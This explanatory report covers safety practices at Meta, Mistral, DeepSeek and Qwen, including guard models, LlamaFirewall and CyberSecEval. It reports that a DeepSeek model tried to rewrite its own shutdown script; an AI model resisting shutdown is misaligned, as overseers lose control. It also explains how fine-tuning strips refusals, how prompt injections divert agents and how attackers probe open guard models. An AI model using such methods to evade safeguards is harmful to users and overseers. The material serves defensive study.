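# Safety practices adopted by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team

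## Open weights, the four developers and what counts as adoption

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Developers often publish them but keep the training data and code private, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in China all release open-weight language models. They differ in which safety practices they have adopted and in how much of that adoption outsiders can check.

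A closed model stays on its developer's servers. People reach it through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer sees the traffic, can block an account and can quickly change the model for everyone. With open weights, much of that control passes to the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model in a product or service.

### What changes once the weights are out

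A developer cannot recall or patch a copy of a model that someone else has downloaded. It can take the download page offline and publish a corrected version, but older copies keep working and nobody has to install the correction. Copies also spread fast. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), four platforms offered the weights of that 816-billion-parameter model on the day of its release in October, and two Apple desktop machines with a terabyte of memory between them are enough to run it. A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer has to enforce it through the courts after a breach. According to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), the licence for Muse Spark Open includes an acceptable use policy and requires a separate agreement from companies that earn more than $20 million a month. Lambert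 expected many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

Whoever runs a downloaded model also decides whether to run any filters with it. A company that hosts a model usually adds system-level safeguards that are not part of the weights, such as software that screens requests and answers, monitoring for abuse, or checks on accounts. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported on DeepSeek's new risk policy for the Chinese business outlet Yicai and noted that the guardrails on the company's servers are not included in the download. Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, found that a DeepSeek model attempted to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

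Further training can undo a model's refusals. A model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent because of patterns in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them by fine-tuning. This is a short extra round of training on chosen examples, which companies routinely use to adapt a model to tasks such as legal drafting. Fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with full answers trains the model to comply, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Developers cannot easily block this without also blocking legitimate customisation, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Meta pointed users to a tool for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open.

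A developer therefore has to do most of its safety work on an open model before release, and the decision to release is the last one it fully controls.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training comes after the main training run and teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them by default. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals, and jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make the model answer requests it learned to refuse, can get around them. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful behaviour, where lower is safer. Some instead report a refusal rate, where higher is safer. In Mistral's own tests, its Large 4 model had an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious hacking requests from three public test sets, compared with 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.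 These results apply to the models as released, and a fine-tuned copy could score very differently.

A guard model is a separate, usually small model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding software can block unsafe ones. It protects only where a deployer installs it. In the model card for Muse Spark Open, which Lambert quotes, Meta recommends adding guardrails suited to the specific use. According to the card, Meta also gave the open version extra safety training to make it more resistant to misuse when no guardrails are present. This training does not necessarily protect against someone who retrains the model.

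Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example in biology or hacking. They inform the release decision but don't protect anyone directly. Testers usually run them before applying safeguards, to learn what the model could do for someone who had removed the protections. That is a worst case for a closed model but close to the ordinary condition of use for an open one. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's policy now requires candidates for open release to be tested without service-level safeguards. This removes the server's filters but leaves the refusal training in place. A stricter test would use a copy of the model whose refusals the testers had also trained away.

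Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in the weights survives further training by someone who wants to remove it. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, on the reasoning that an attacker can restore a suppressed answer more easily than teach the model something it never learned. Alibaba reported a step in this direction for its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, the company kept training data on finding and fixing software flaws and removed data aimed at boosting attack skills. Because the model's weights are not open, outsiders cannot download and retrain it anyway.

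A safety framework is a developer's written policy stating which risks it tests for, the thresholds at which it acts, and how it responds. Frameworks differ a good deal in what they compare a model with. DeepSeek's framework sorts each candidate model partly by whether it matches the strongest model already available to download. This comparison helps assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools and models make possible.

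### The four developers in December 2026

Meta now has both an open and a closed line of models. Its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, have closed weights. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced them through the company's API on 12 October, and the open-weight Muse Spark Open followed three days later. The gap in capability between the two lines is considerable. Muse Wonder ranked fourth in late November on Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between anonymous answers, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Lambert placed Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and behind two other Chinese open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It may be weaker than that placement suggests on some tasks. In Mistral's chart of results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, Muse Spark Open scores 6% and V4.1 Flash 31%.

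Mistral, based in Paris, offered its one-trillion-parameter flagship, Large 4, only as a hosted preview for about three weeks in October, then released the weights of an improved version on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, but it leads V4.1 Flash only narrowly, 19.7% to 19.3%, on FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code.

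DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, releases its models mainly under the permissive MIT licence. The main thing it keeps to itself is the filtering on its own service. A dated release list appears beside its announcement of R1, the reasoning model that made the company widely known in January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025). The list shows a preview of V4 in April 2026, the general release of V4-Pro in August and V4.1-Flash in September. An update, V4.1-Flash-1017, followed on 17 October, and *Latest open artifacts (#25)* counted it among that month's open releases (Brand and Lambert, 2026). DeepSeek also runs V4.1-Flash for its own customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026).

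Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud group. Its top model is now available only through an API. That model, Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November with 2.4 trillion parameters and closed weights. In July the team had said it would soon release the weights of Qwen3.8, another model of that size, according to TechNode's *Alibaba outlines Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models. It made Qwen3.8-Flash downloadable in August, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026). The newest is Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covered on 4 December. It has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use. The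 3.8 generation's Max model ranked 26th on Arena's overall table, and no Chinese model was in the top 20.

None of the four makes the strongest open-weight model. In the October edition of its Intelligence Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 58 points to the leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, and 46 to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had yet to be released. V4.1-Flash-1017 and GLM-5.3 led among models with weights already available. The gap between open and closed models had grown from 3 points to 12, but the firm had also changed the tests, and 60% of the index now relies on private test sets or held-out answers, which are harder for developers to train towards. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long open models took to match earlier scores by closed ones, and on 3 December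 put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

These rankings matter for safety because the harm a release can add depends on what is already available. If an open model is three months behind the frontier, defenders have three months to prepare for its capabilities. A model that is much less capable than others already available for download gives attackers little extra help, even if its refusals are weak.

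### Four levels of adoption

A claim such as "DeepSeek tests its models for catastrophic risks" could mean several things, so this report distinguishes four stages of adoption. A practice is *announced* when the developer has publicly said it uses the practice or will use it. It is *documented in detail* when the developer has published enough for an outsider to understand the method and the standard for passing. It is *applied to a released model* when evidence ties it to a particular model that people can use. It is *confirmed by outsiders* when someone the developer does not control has checked the practice, or its effect, on that model.

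A simple example is DeepSeek's testing without service-level safeguards, which the company announced on 3 December 2026 in a 12-page policy summary. The practice is only partly documented. The summary names four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and three tiers, and it requires an ethics committee to approve the riskier open releases. But as ChinaTechNews pointed out, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits. There is also no example yet of DeepSeek applying the policy, since V4.1-Flash-1017 came out almost seven weeks before the policy. Future model cards, the documents that developers publish with each model, are to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it went ahead with the release, so the next open release should show whether DeepSeek applies the policy. Outside confirmation will also have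 to wait for that release. The Concordia AI result does not count as confirmation, because Concordia measured how a model behaves with and without filters and did not check whether DeepSeek runs such tests itself.

Practices do not always reach the levels in order. Alibaba has said that it added safety training to Qwen4-Max against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This links the practice to a released model, though only on the company's word, and Alibaba has given very little detail about the method. A practice's level can also change over time, and one that was only announced in December may be routine by spring.

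### What the evidence can show

A company's policy or blog post is good evidence of what the company will commit to in public, but weaker evidence of results, because the company chooses what to measure. One example comes from an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested ability and not safety. CAISI (2026) found that on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, the model looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both then about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which it had fixed in advance and which included unpublished tests, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, then about eight months old. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's figure on a public science benchmark, so the difference seems to come from the choice of tests and not from false reporting.

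A model card covers one model. If it gives a method and a score, it can show that the developer applied a practice to that model, though the developer still wrote the card. Outside tests can show whether a safeguard works, and open weights make these tests easier. CAISI, for example, ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on hardware it had rented, so it did not depend on DeepSeek's servers. Each test result applies only to one version at certain settings, with or without filters, and a reader needs to know which.

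Companies have reason to be careful in legal filings, such as reports to regulators or statements in court, because falsehoods carry penalties. But these filings often cover little beyond what the law requires or the lawsuit concerns, and authorities may keep them confidential. Government orders are a different kind of source. In October, Brand and Lambert described an order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. The order proves what the department decided, but it does not measure the models.

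A developer may have tested for biological risk even if its documents don't mention it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's policy requires traceable internal written records before a model in the highest tier is openly released. The company has not committed to publishing its full analyses, however, so it could follow its policy and publish only a short statement in a model card. Publication can also lag behind release. When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it put detailed results in the model card and said a full evaluation report would follow. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, since a precise account of where a model helps with a pathogen would also help people who want to cause harm.

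When a developer has not reported a safety test, we can say only that it has published no evidence of the test, which is a weaker claim than saying it did not run one. The missing evidence is a stronger sign that the test was not run if the developer reported the same test for an earlier model or if a law required publication. Even if the developer did run the test, unpublished results don't help a deployer who has downloaded the weights and must decide which filters to add.

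## Meta's free safety tools: Llama Guard, LlamaFirewall and CyberSecEval

Meta gives away several filters that deployers can put around a downloaded model. It began in December 2023 with Purple Llama, a project named after Llama, Meta's line of open-weight models before Muse, and the purple teams in computer security that both attack a system, as red teams do, and defend it, as blue teams do. The launch consisted of a 27-page guide to responsible use, a guard model called Llama Guard and a set of security tests called CyberSecEval, according to the software developer Willison in *Announcing Purple Llama*. Meta put the tests under the permissive MIT licence and the guard models under its Llama community licences, as the project description archived by Ecosyste.ms in March 2025 shows.

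Later additions extended the project to agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Meta still listed the safety tools on its websites in 2026, but the newest versions date from 2025.

| Tool | First release | Newest version | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Llama Guard 4, April 2025 | Labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe |
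| CyberSecEval | December 2023 | CyberSecEval 4, 2025 | Tests a model's security risks and skills |
| Prompt Guard | 2024 | Prompt Guard 2, April 2025 | Detects jailbreaks and injected instructions |
| CodeShield | 2024 | Part of LlamaFirewall since April 2025 | Scans generated code for security flaws |
| LlamaFirewall | April 2025 | Package 1.0.3, May 2025 | Runs several guards together around an agent |

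### How Llama Guard labels a message

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify conversations. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard does a similar job, and Mistral offers a moderation service. Moderation tools existed before 2023, mostly for website comments, but in *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) saw several problems with using them with chatbots. The tools did not distinguish between what a user asks and what the model answers. Each enforced a fixed policy, and customers could not retrain the tools because they had access only through an API.

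Llama Guard takes its policy as ordinary text, which a deployer can edit. For each check, the deployer's software assembles a prompt that starts with an instruction to look for unsafe content in either the user's messages or the model's answers. The prompt then gives a numbered list of hazards, with a description of what is and is not acceptable under each, followed by the conversation and the required answer format. Llama Guard outputs either "safe" or "unsafe", and adds a second line after "unsafe" with the codes of the hazards involved.

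In an example from the Llama Guard paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard labels the question safe and the answer unsafe, with the code for criminal planning. The same model does both checks, and only the wording of the instruction changes. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, software must leave out the reply when checking a user's message, but must include the message before it when checking a reply, because a reply often makes no sense alone.

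The label by itself doesn't show how close the decision was. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens, so the probability of the first one can serve as a score:

*s* = P(first token is "unsafe", given the hazard list and the conversation)

The deployer chooses a threshold *t* and blocks the message when *s* is at least *t*. Choosing whichever word is more likely is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.5. A homework helper for children might block at 0.2, which would also stop some harmless questions, while a tool for crime novelists might use 0.8. To get a score for one hazard, the deployer can include only that hazard in the list.

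### What the original paper found

Meta built the first Llama Guard from the smallest Llama 2 model, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers took opening prompts from Anthropic's published harmlessness dataset and had an internal Llama model write a mix of cooperative and refusing answers. Meta's in-house red team then labelled each prompt and answer. The researchers used three quarters of the resulting 13,997 pairs for training and the rest for testing. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about suicide and self-harm. Training took only 500 steps on a single machine with eight GPUs.

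A guard model trained this way could learn that questions about guns are unsafe, whatever policy the deployer supplies. To prevent this, the researchers varied the list of hazards in some of the training examples. In some, they deleted random hazards that the example did not violate. In others, they deleted every hazard that the example did violate and changed its label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering of the hazards so that the model could not memorise the codes.

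The paper scores each tool by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flags. The area summarises both across all thresholds for flagging a message, and a perfect tool scores 1.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
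| Meta's own answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

The results on Meta's own data overstate Llama Guard's lead, because it had trained on examples from the same source, labeled by the same people. OpenAI's tool, which has no category for guns and illegal weapons, scored 0.035 on prompts about them. ToxicChat is a fairer test because none of the three tools had trained on it. Llama Guard still came first, but by a much smaller margin, and all three did far worse on ToxicChat than on the other sets.

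Llama Guard adapted well to other safety policies, through either changes to its prompt or further training. On OpenAI's test set, it scored 0.837 with its original hazard list and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in the prompt. Adding two to four examples per category raised the score to 0.872, slightly above OpenAI's own tool. When trained on a fifth of the ToxicChat training data, Llama Guard did about as well as an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it.

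Inan and colleagues acknowledged Llama Guard's main weaknesses. All its fine-tuning data was in English, it could misjudge anything that required knowledge it lacked, and a user might insert text that manipulates it.

### Later versions and the MLCommons hazard list

Llama Guard's original policy covered six hazards: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta had written the list as a sample, and other developers had their own, which made guard models hard to compare. Meta later switched to a list from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks. It explained in *Llama Guard 3 8B* that it hoped to encourage a common industry standard.

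The MLCommons list has 13 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Meta added a fourteenth, code interpreter abuse, which covers attempts to misuse systems that let a model run programs. Some categories are very broad. "Indiscriminate weapons" covers nerve gas, anthrax, nuclear bombs and cluster munitions, and hacking falls under non-violent crimes along with fraud and theft. Others will not suit every product. Meta's default wording for specialised advice rules out medical, financial and legal advice, so the maker of a medical assistant would have to rewrite or delete that entry before using the filter.

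Llama Guard 3 came in three sizes. The main version has 8 billion parameters and handles eight languages. An 11-billion-parameter version accepts images, and a 1-billion-parameter version can run on small devices. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B* lists only the 13 MLCommons hazards for the smallest version. In Meta's internal tests, Llama Guard 3 did better than both its predecessor and GPT-4, which was given the same hazard list but no further training.

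Llama Guard 4 is a single 12-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images. Meta made it from Llama 4 Scout, in which every token passes through a shared block of parameters and one of 16 specialised blocks. Meta removed the specialised blocks and trained what was left on labelled safety examples. The result fits on a single GPU. According to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, it caught 69% of unsafe answers in English on Meta's own test set and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Its catch rate was 4 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3's, and its false alarm rate was 3 points lower. On other languages and on prompts with images, it caught between 41% and 61%.

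Those results are modest for a fourth version, and there is little to compare them with. Meta left other companies' guard models out of the comparisons in its model card, which NVIDIA reproduces on its hosting service, because those models usually follow different safety policies. The shared MLCommons list had not yet resolved those differences. Meta also warns that judgements about defamation, intellectual property and elections may depend on current facts that the guard model doesn't have.

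### Why most alarms can be false

A small error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It stops 900 harmful prompts and misses 100, but it also stops 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 8% of the 10,890 alarms are correct.

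The general formula for precision is

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the filter flags. If half of all prompts were harmful, the same filter would be right 99% of the time. Test sets often look more like this second case. In the data for the original Llama Guard, 48% of the prompts were unsafe, so its high scores say little about how many alarms would be false on an ordinary service.

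Meta's figures for Llama Guard 4 in English would give a much worse ratio. If 1,000 of a million answers were harmful, a filter with those rates would catch 690 of them and wrongly flag 109,890 safe ones, so about one alarm in 160 would be correct. Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, since the safe examples in such test sets tend to be harder to classify than everyday conversation. Meta also averaged the rates over hazard categories. A deployer would still need to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before switching the filter on.

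How much false alarms matter depends on how the service responds to them. If it only declines to answer, 1% of harmless prompts in the first example go unanswered, and most users can rephrase. If a human reviewer spends a minute on each alarm, the service needs about 180 hours of work to find 900 harmful prompts. Automatically suspending accounts would be even worse.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful prompts through. A deployer can also send only the flagged messages to a second, more expensive filter. If that filter had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, 810 harmful prompts and about 100 harmless ones would remain flagged. In practice, two filters often misclassify the same messages, so the gain would be smaller. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking prompts prevented more violations than checking the main model's answers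 but also led to more refusals. Checking answers gives the main model a chance to handle a dangerous question safely by itself.

### Prompt Guard and the parts of LlamaFirewall

Llama Guard checks for harmful content, but an attack on an agent may contain nothing that looks harmful. For example, a web page could include a hidden line telling the agent to forward the user's latest emails to a certain address. This is a prompt injection, which is text from an outside source that the model treats as an instruction. Unlike a jailbreak, which usually comes from the user, an injection often harms the user.

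Purple Llama initially had almost nothing on prompt injection. Willison (2023) complained that the guide mentioned it only once and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions. He argued that protection against injection mattered much more than the topics covered by the first CyberSecEval, and that Meta had probably said so little because its researchers, like everyone else, did not know how to fix the problem. Meta added injection tests to CyberSecEval four months later and then released Prompt Guard.

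Prompt Guard is a much smaller and simpler model than Llama Guard. It takes a piece of text and returns a score for whether the text is malicious. It generates no text and needs no list of hazards. The first version had separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, but Prompt Guard 2 has only "benign" and "malicious". It comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The larger also covers attacks in languages other than English, and the smaller catches slightly fewer attacks. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta advises developers to train the model further on examples from their own application.

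It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so software has to split longer text into segments and scan each one, which makes a false alarm more likely. A 10,000-token document needs about 20 segments. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless documents of that length would trigger at least one.

SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools* reports that Meta released LlamaFirewall together with Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4. LlamaFirewall places three guards around an agent: Prompt Guard 2, Agent Alignment Checks and CodeShield (The Hacker News, 2025). Prompt Guard 2 scans incoming text from users and tools.

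Agent Alignment Checks, or AlignmentCheck, audits what the agent does with that text. A second language model compares the agent's written reasoning, tool calls and output with the user's original goal. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the auditor as Llama 4 Maverick, a large general-purpose model. If a user asked for a summary of a web page and the agent starts composing an email to a stranger, the auditor can flag the change of purpose even though the email's wording is harmless. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) described AlignmentCheck as still experimental. It needs more computing power than a small classifier, and it works less well if the agent's written reasoning leaves out what drives its behaviour.

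CodeShield checks the agent's code before it is run. It uses rules to detect known dangerous patterns, such as building a database query directly from a user's input, which lets an attacker insert commands. Meta measured 96% precision and 79% recall, so CodeShield's warnings were nearly always right, but it missed about a fifth of the insecure code. Developers can also add their own checks to LlamaFirewall by writing a search pattern or a prompt.

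Meta tested the two injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich in which an agent carries out 97 ordinary tasks in simulated applications while planted text tries to divert it. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) reported these results:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

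Together, the two guards stopped about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If they had missed attacks independently, only about 1.2% of attacks would have succeeded, so they seem to miss some of the same ones. The agent also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks with both guards active (42.7%), a drop that The Daily Pac called modest.

These figures come from a fixed set of attacks. An attacker can download Prompt Guard, try different wordings against it in private, and use one that it labels benign. Any guard model with open weights has this weakness. A secret filter can still have flaws, but attackers have to look for them on a live service, where the operator may notice them.

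Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the Mozilla Foundation, tested ten injection detectors from other makers in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*. It mixed about 11,000 emails containing attacks with a similar number of harmless prompts. Three detectors caught every attack but also flagged more than half of the harmless prompts, which gave them a precision of 63% to 64%. PIGuard, which Mozilla.ai judged the best overall, caught 96% of the attacks and flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. Another detector, Sentinel, caught 82% of attacks in emails but only 2% of attacks in tables. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset and were not ordinary emails, so false-alarm rates on a real inbox could differ. The test did not cover Prompt Guard, but its results are a good reason to test any detector on the kind of text it will scan.

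In the same study, Mozilla.ai tested two small judge models on spotting faulty tool calls, a task neither had been trained for. Both did poorly, and one often gave different verdicts on the same case in repeated runs. Meta uses a much larger model as the auditor in AlignmentCheck, which may avoid some of these problems but costs more per check.

According to Chennabasappa and colleagues, Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production. Meta's personal agent, Muse, which launched in September 2026, shows what other safeguards a company may put around a model. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes separate classifiers that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to find prompt injections. The agent also works in an isolated part of a virtual computer, cannot see real passwords, and can reach the outside world only through a control layer that it cannot override. Meta designed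 these safeguards assuming that some attacks will get past the model. It offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful injection affecting one user.

### What CyberSecEval measures

CyberSecEval tests models rather than protecting them. The first version, from December 2023, measured how often a model writes insecure code and how often it helps with a cyberattack. The attack section had 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten stages or methods in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Meta tested seven Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT models. On average, they suggested vulnerable code in 30% of cases and complied with 53% of the attack requests, according to *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023). The better coding models were more likely to suggest insecure code. An answer that complied with an attack request was not necessarily useful, since it could be wrong or widely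 known.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) followed in April 2024 and added tests of prompt injection and of whether a model would misuse a code interpreter. Between 26% and 41% of the injections succeeded, depending on the model. The models tested included GPT-4 and a Mistral model as well as Meta's own. The paper concluded that training a model to resist attacks had not solved the problem. It also tested whether models could write inputs that exploit deliberate flaws in small programs. Models that could code did better, but none was proficient.

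The second version of CyberSecEval also measured how often models wrongly refused harmless requests that sound suspicious. Meta added this test because a model could get a perfect score on the first version's attack prompts by refusing every security-related request, though it would then be useless to people who defend networks.

The third version, released in August 2024, added tests for prompt injections hidden in images, automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one person) and attacks that a model carries out by itself. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta applied the suite to Llama 3 and several competing models and found that its free safeguards reduced several of the risks, for other companies' models as well as its own.

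CyberSecEval 4 turned to defence with two additions, which Meta's *Llama Protections* describes. AutoPatchBench measures whether an AI system can repair security flaws in native code, which is compiled to run directly on a processor. CyberSOCEval, which Meta built with the security company CrowdStrike, covers the work of a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack.

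For *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) ran real malware on an isolated Windows machine and recorded what it did. The samples included ransomware, password stealers and programs that disable antivirus software. A Llama model drafted questions about the recordings, and security experts checked every question and edited it where necessary, which left 609. Each has up to ten options, and a model scores only if it picks exactly the correct ones. The models tested in 2025 answered between 23% and 34% correctly. In a second test, on published reports about attackers, models that could read images scored between 43% and 53% when given the pages as images, and 5 to 10 points more when given the text instead. Models that reason at length before answering had a much smaller advantage than in mathematics or coding.

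These percentages, including the 53% compliance rate for models from 2023, apply only to the models tested, so a developer choosing a model in late 2026 would have to run the tests again. The suite's methods are public, and its age has given other researchers time to examine them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding prompts, calls the suite the longest-running set of cybersecurity benchmarks for language models. It also points out that the first version reports no measure of inter-rater reliability, which is how often separate judges agree on whether an answer complied. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the 53% depends on who or what did the judging.

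CrowdStrike has since raised a broader objection to public tests, which implicitly applies to CyberSOCEval, the suite it helped to build. Developers may train on leaked questions, which raises scores without improving the skill. CrowdStrike warns in *Benchmaxxing* that attackers can also learn which weaknesses defenders choose to measure and look for others. CyberSOCEval is especially exposed to the first problem because it is meant to give developers a target for improvement. CrowdStrike originally announced it as a way for organisations to see which AI systems would help against real attacks.

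### Outside use and upkeep in 2026

Other organisations have built Meta's safety tools into their own products. NVIDIA hosts Llama Guard 4, and Microsoft's model catalogue includes Llama Guard 3. Mozilla.ai's toolkit for comparing guard models supports the text versions of Llama Guard 3. It leaves out Llama Guard 4 because that model's image processing would complicate the software, according to the toolkit's *Llama Guard* page.

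Meta reports working with MLCommons and with HELM, a Stanford University project that compares language models, to bring CyberSecEval into their benchmarks. AT&T, Bell Canada and the customer-service company Zendesk joined a programme that gives selected organisations security tools. These partnerships show interest, but not how many live services run the filters or with what results. By March 2025 the Purple Llama code had 486 forks on GitHub, which are copies made by other people to work on, but many forks never become products.

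Meta's public releases of these tools have slowed. The *llamafirewall* page on piwheels, a site that prepares Python software for small computers, listed 13 releases of the LlamaFirewall package between 23 April and 29 May 2025 and none in the following year. LlamaFirewall's lead developer had spoken of extending it to unsafe tool use and malicious code execution, according to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*. Meta may still have made small repairs to the code without publishing a new package. CyberSecEval was updated later, in November 2025, when the researchers revised the CyberSOCEval paper.

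Meta's documentation for Prompt Guard 2 was still online in August 2026, and its menu listed Llama Guard 4. Both were designed for the Llama 4 models. A deployer can also use them with Muse Spark Open or a DeepSeek model, since they need only the text of the conversation and, for Llama Guard 4, any images. But results from Llama 4 may not carry over, so the deployer would have to test the combination.

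Meta's newer open models come with less specific advice. In its card for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model from August 2026, Meta strongly recommends additional guardrails but names none of its own. Meta evaluated the model with filters on prompts and answers, but *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* does not identify them, so a deployer cannot reproduce the protected system. Guardrails are still needed, since injections succeeded against Muse Glimmer 28.4% of the time on a variant of AgentDojo, compared with 40.3% for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6-27B. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October, it pointed to the model's extra safety training and did not mention a guard model.

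## The rule that safeguards are the deployer's job

Meta's advice to add guardrails to Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open follows a division of labour that it first set out in 2023. The model's developer trains a general-purpose model to refuse some harmful requests and publishes the weights. Whoever builds a product on the model decides what the product should allow, adds filters, tests the whole system and monitors how people use it. Meta's documents call these builders "developers", but this report calls them deployers.

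### How Meta's wording changed

Meta published the first version of its *Responsible Use Guide* with Llama 2 in July 2023. The guide made companies deploying the model responsible for assessing the risks of their own product and applying good practice. It divided the work into four stages: choosing a use, fine-tuning the model for it, filtering inputs and outputs, and giving users a way to report problems. A company that followed all of it would write a content policy, have a red team attack the product, check its filters in every language its customers speak, and review samples of the model's answers.

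Meta also warned in the guide that safeguards trained into a model would be imperfect and that people might subvert them. It pointed readers to Microsoft's content filters and a public list of offensive words on GitHub. Meta did not yet have a filter of its own, but released one, Llama Guard, five months later.

The next edition, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), came out with Llama 3 in April. Meta kept much of the text but changed an important sentence, which had said that companies building on open models would "need to ensure" that their products were safe and now said that they would "have more power to ensure" it. Meta now presented the deployer's duty as a freedom, and described Llama as part of a system that put the developer "in the driver seat". The guide also distinguished model-level safety, which comes from training, from system-level safety, which covers the protections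 around the model.

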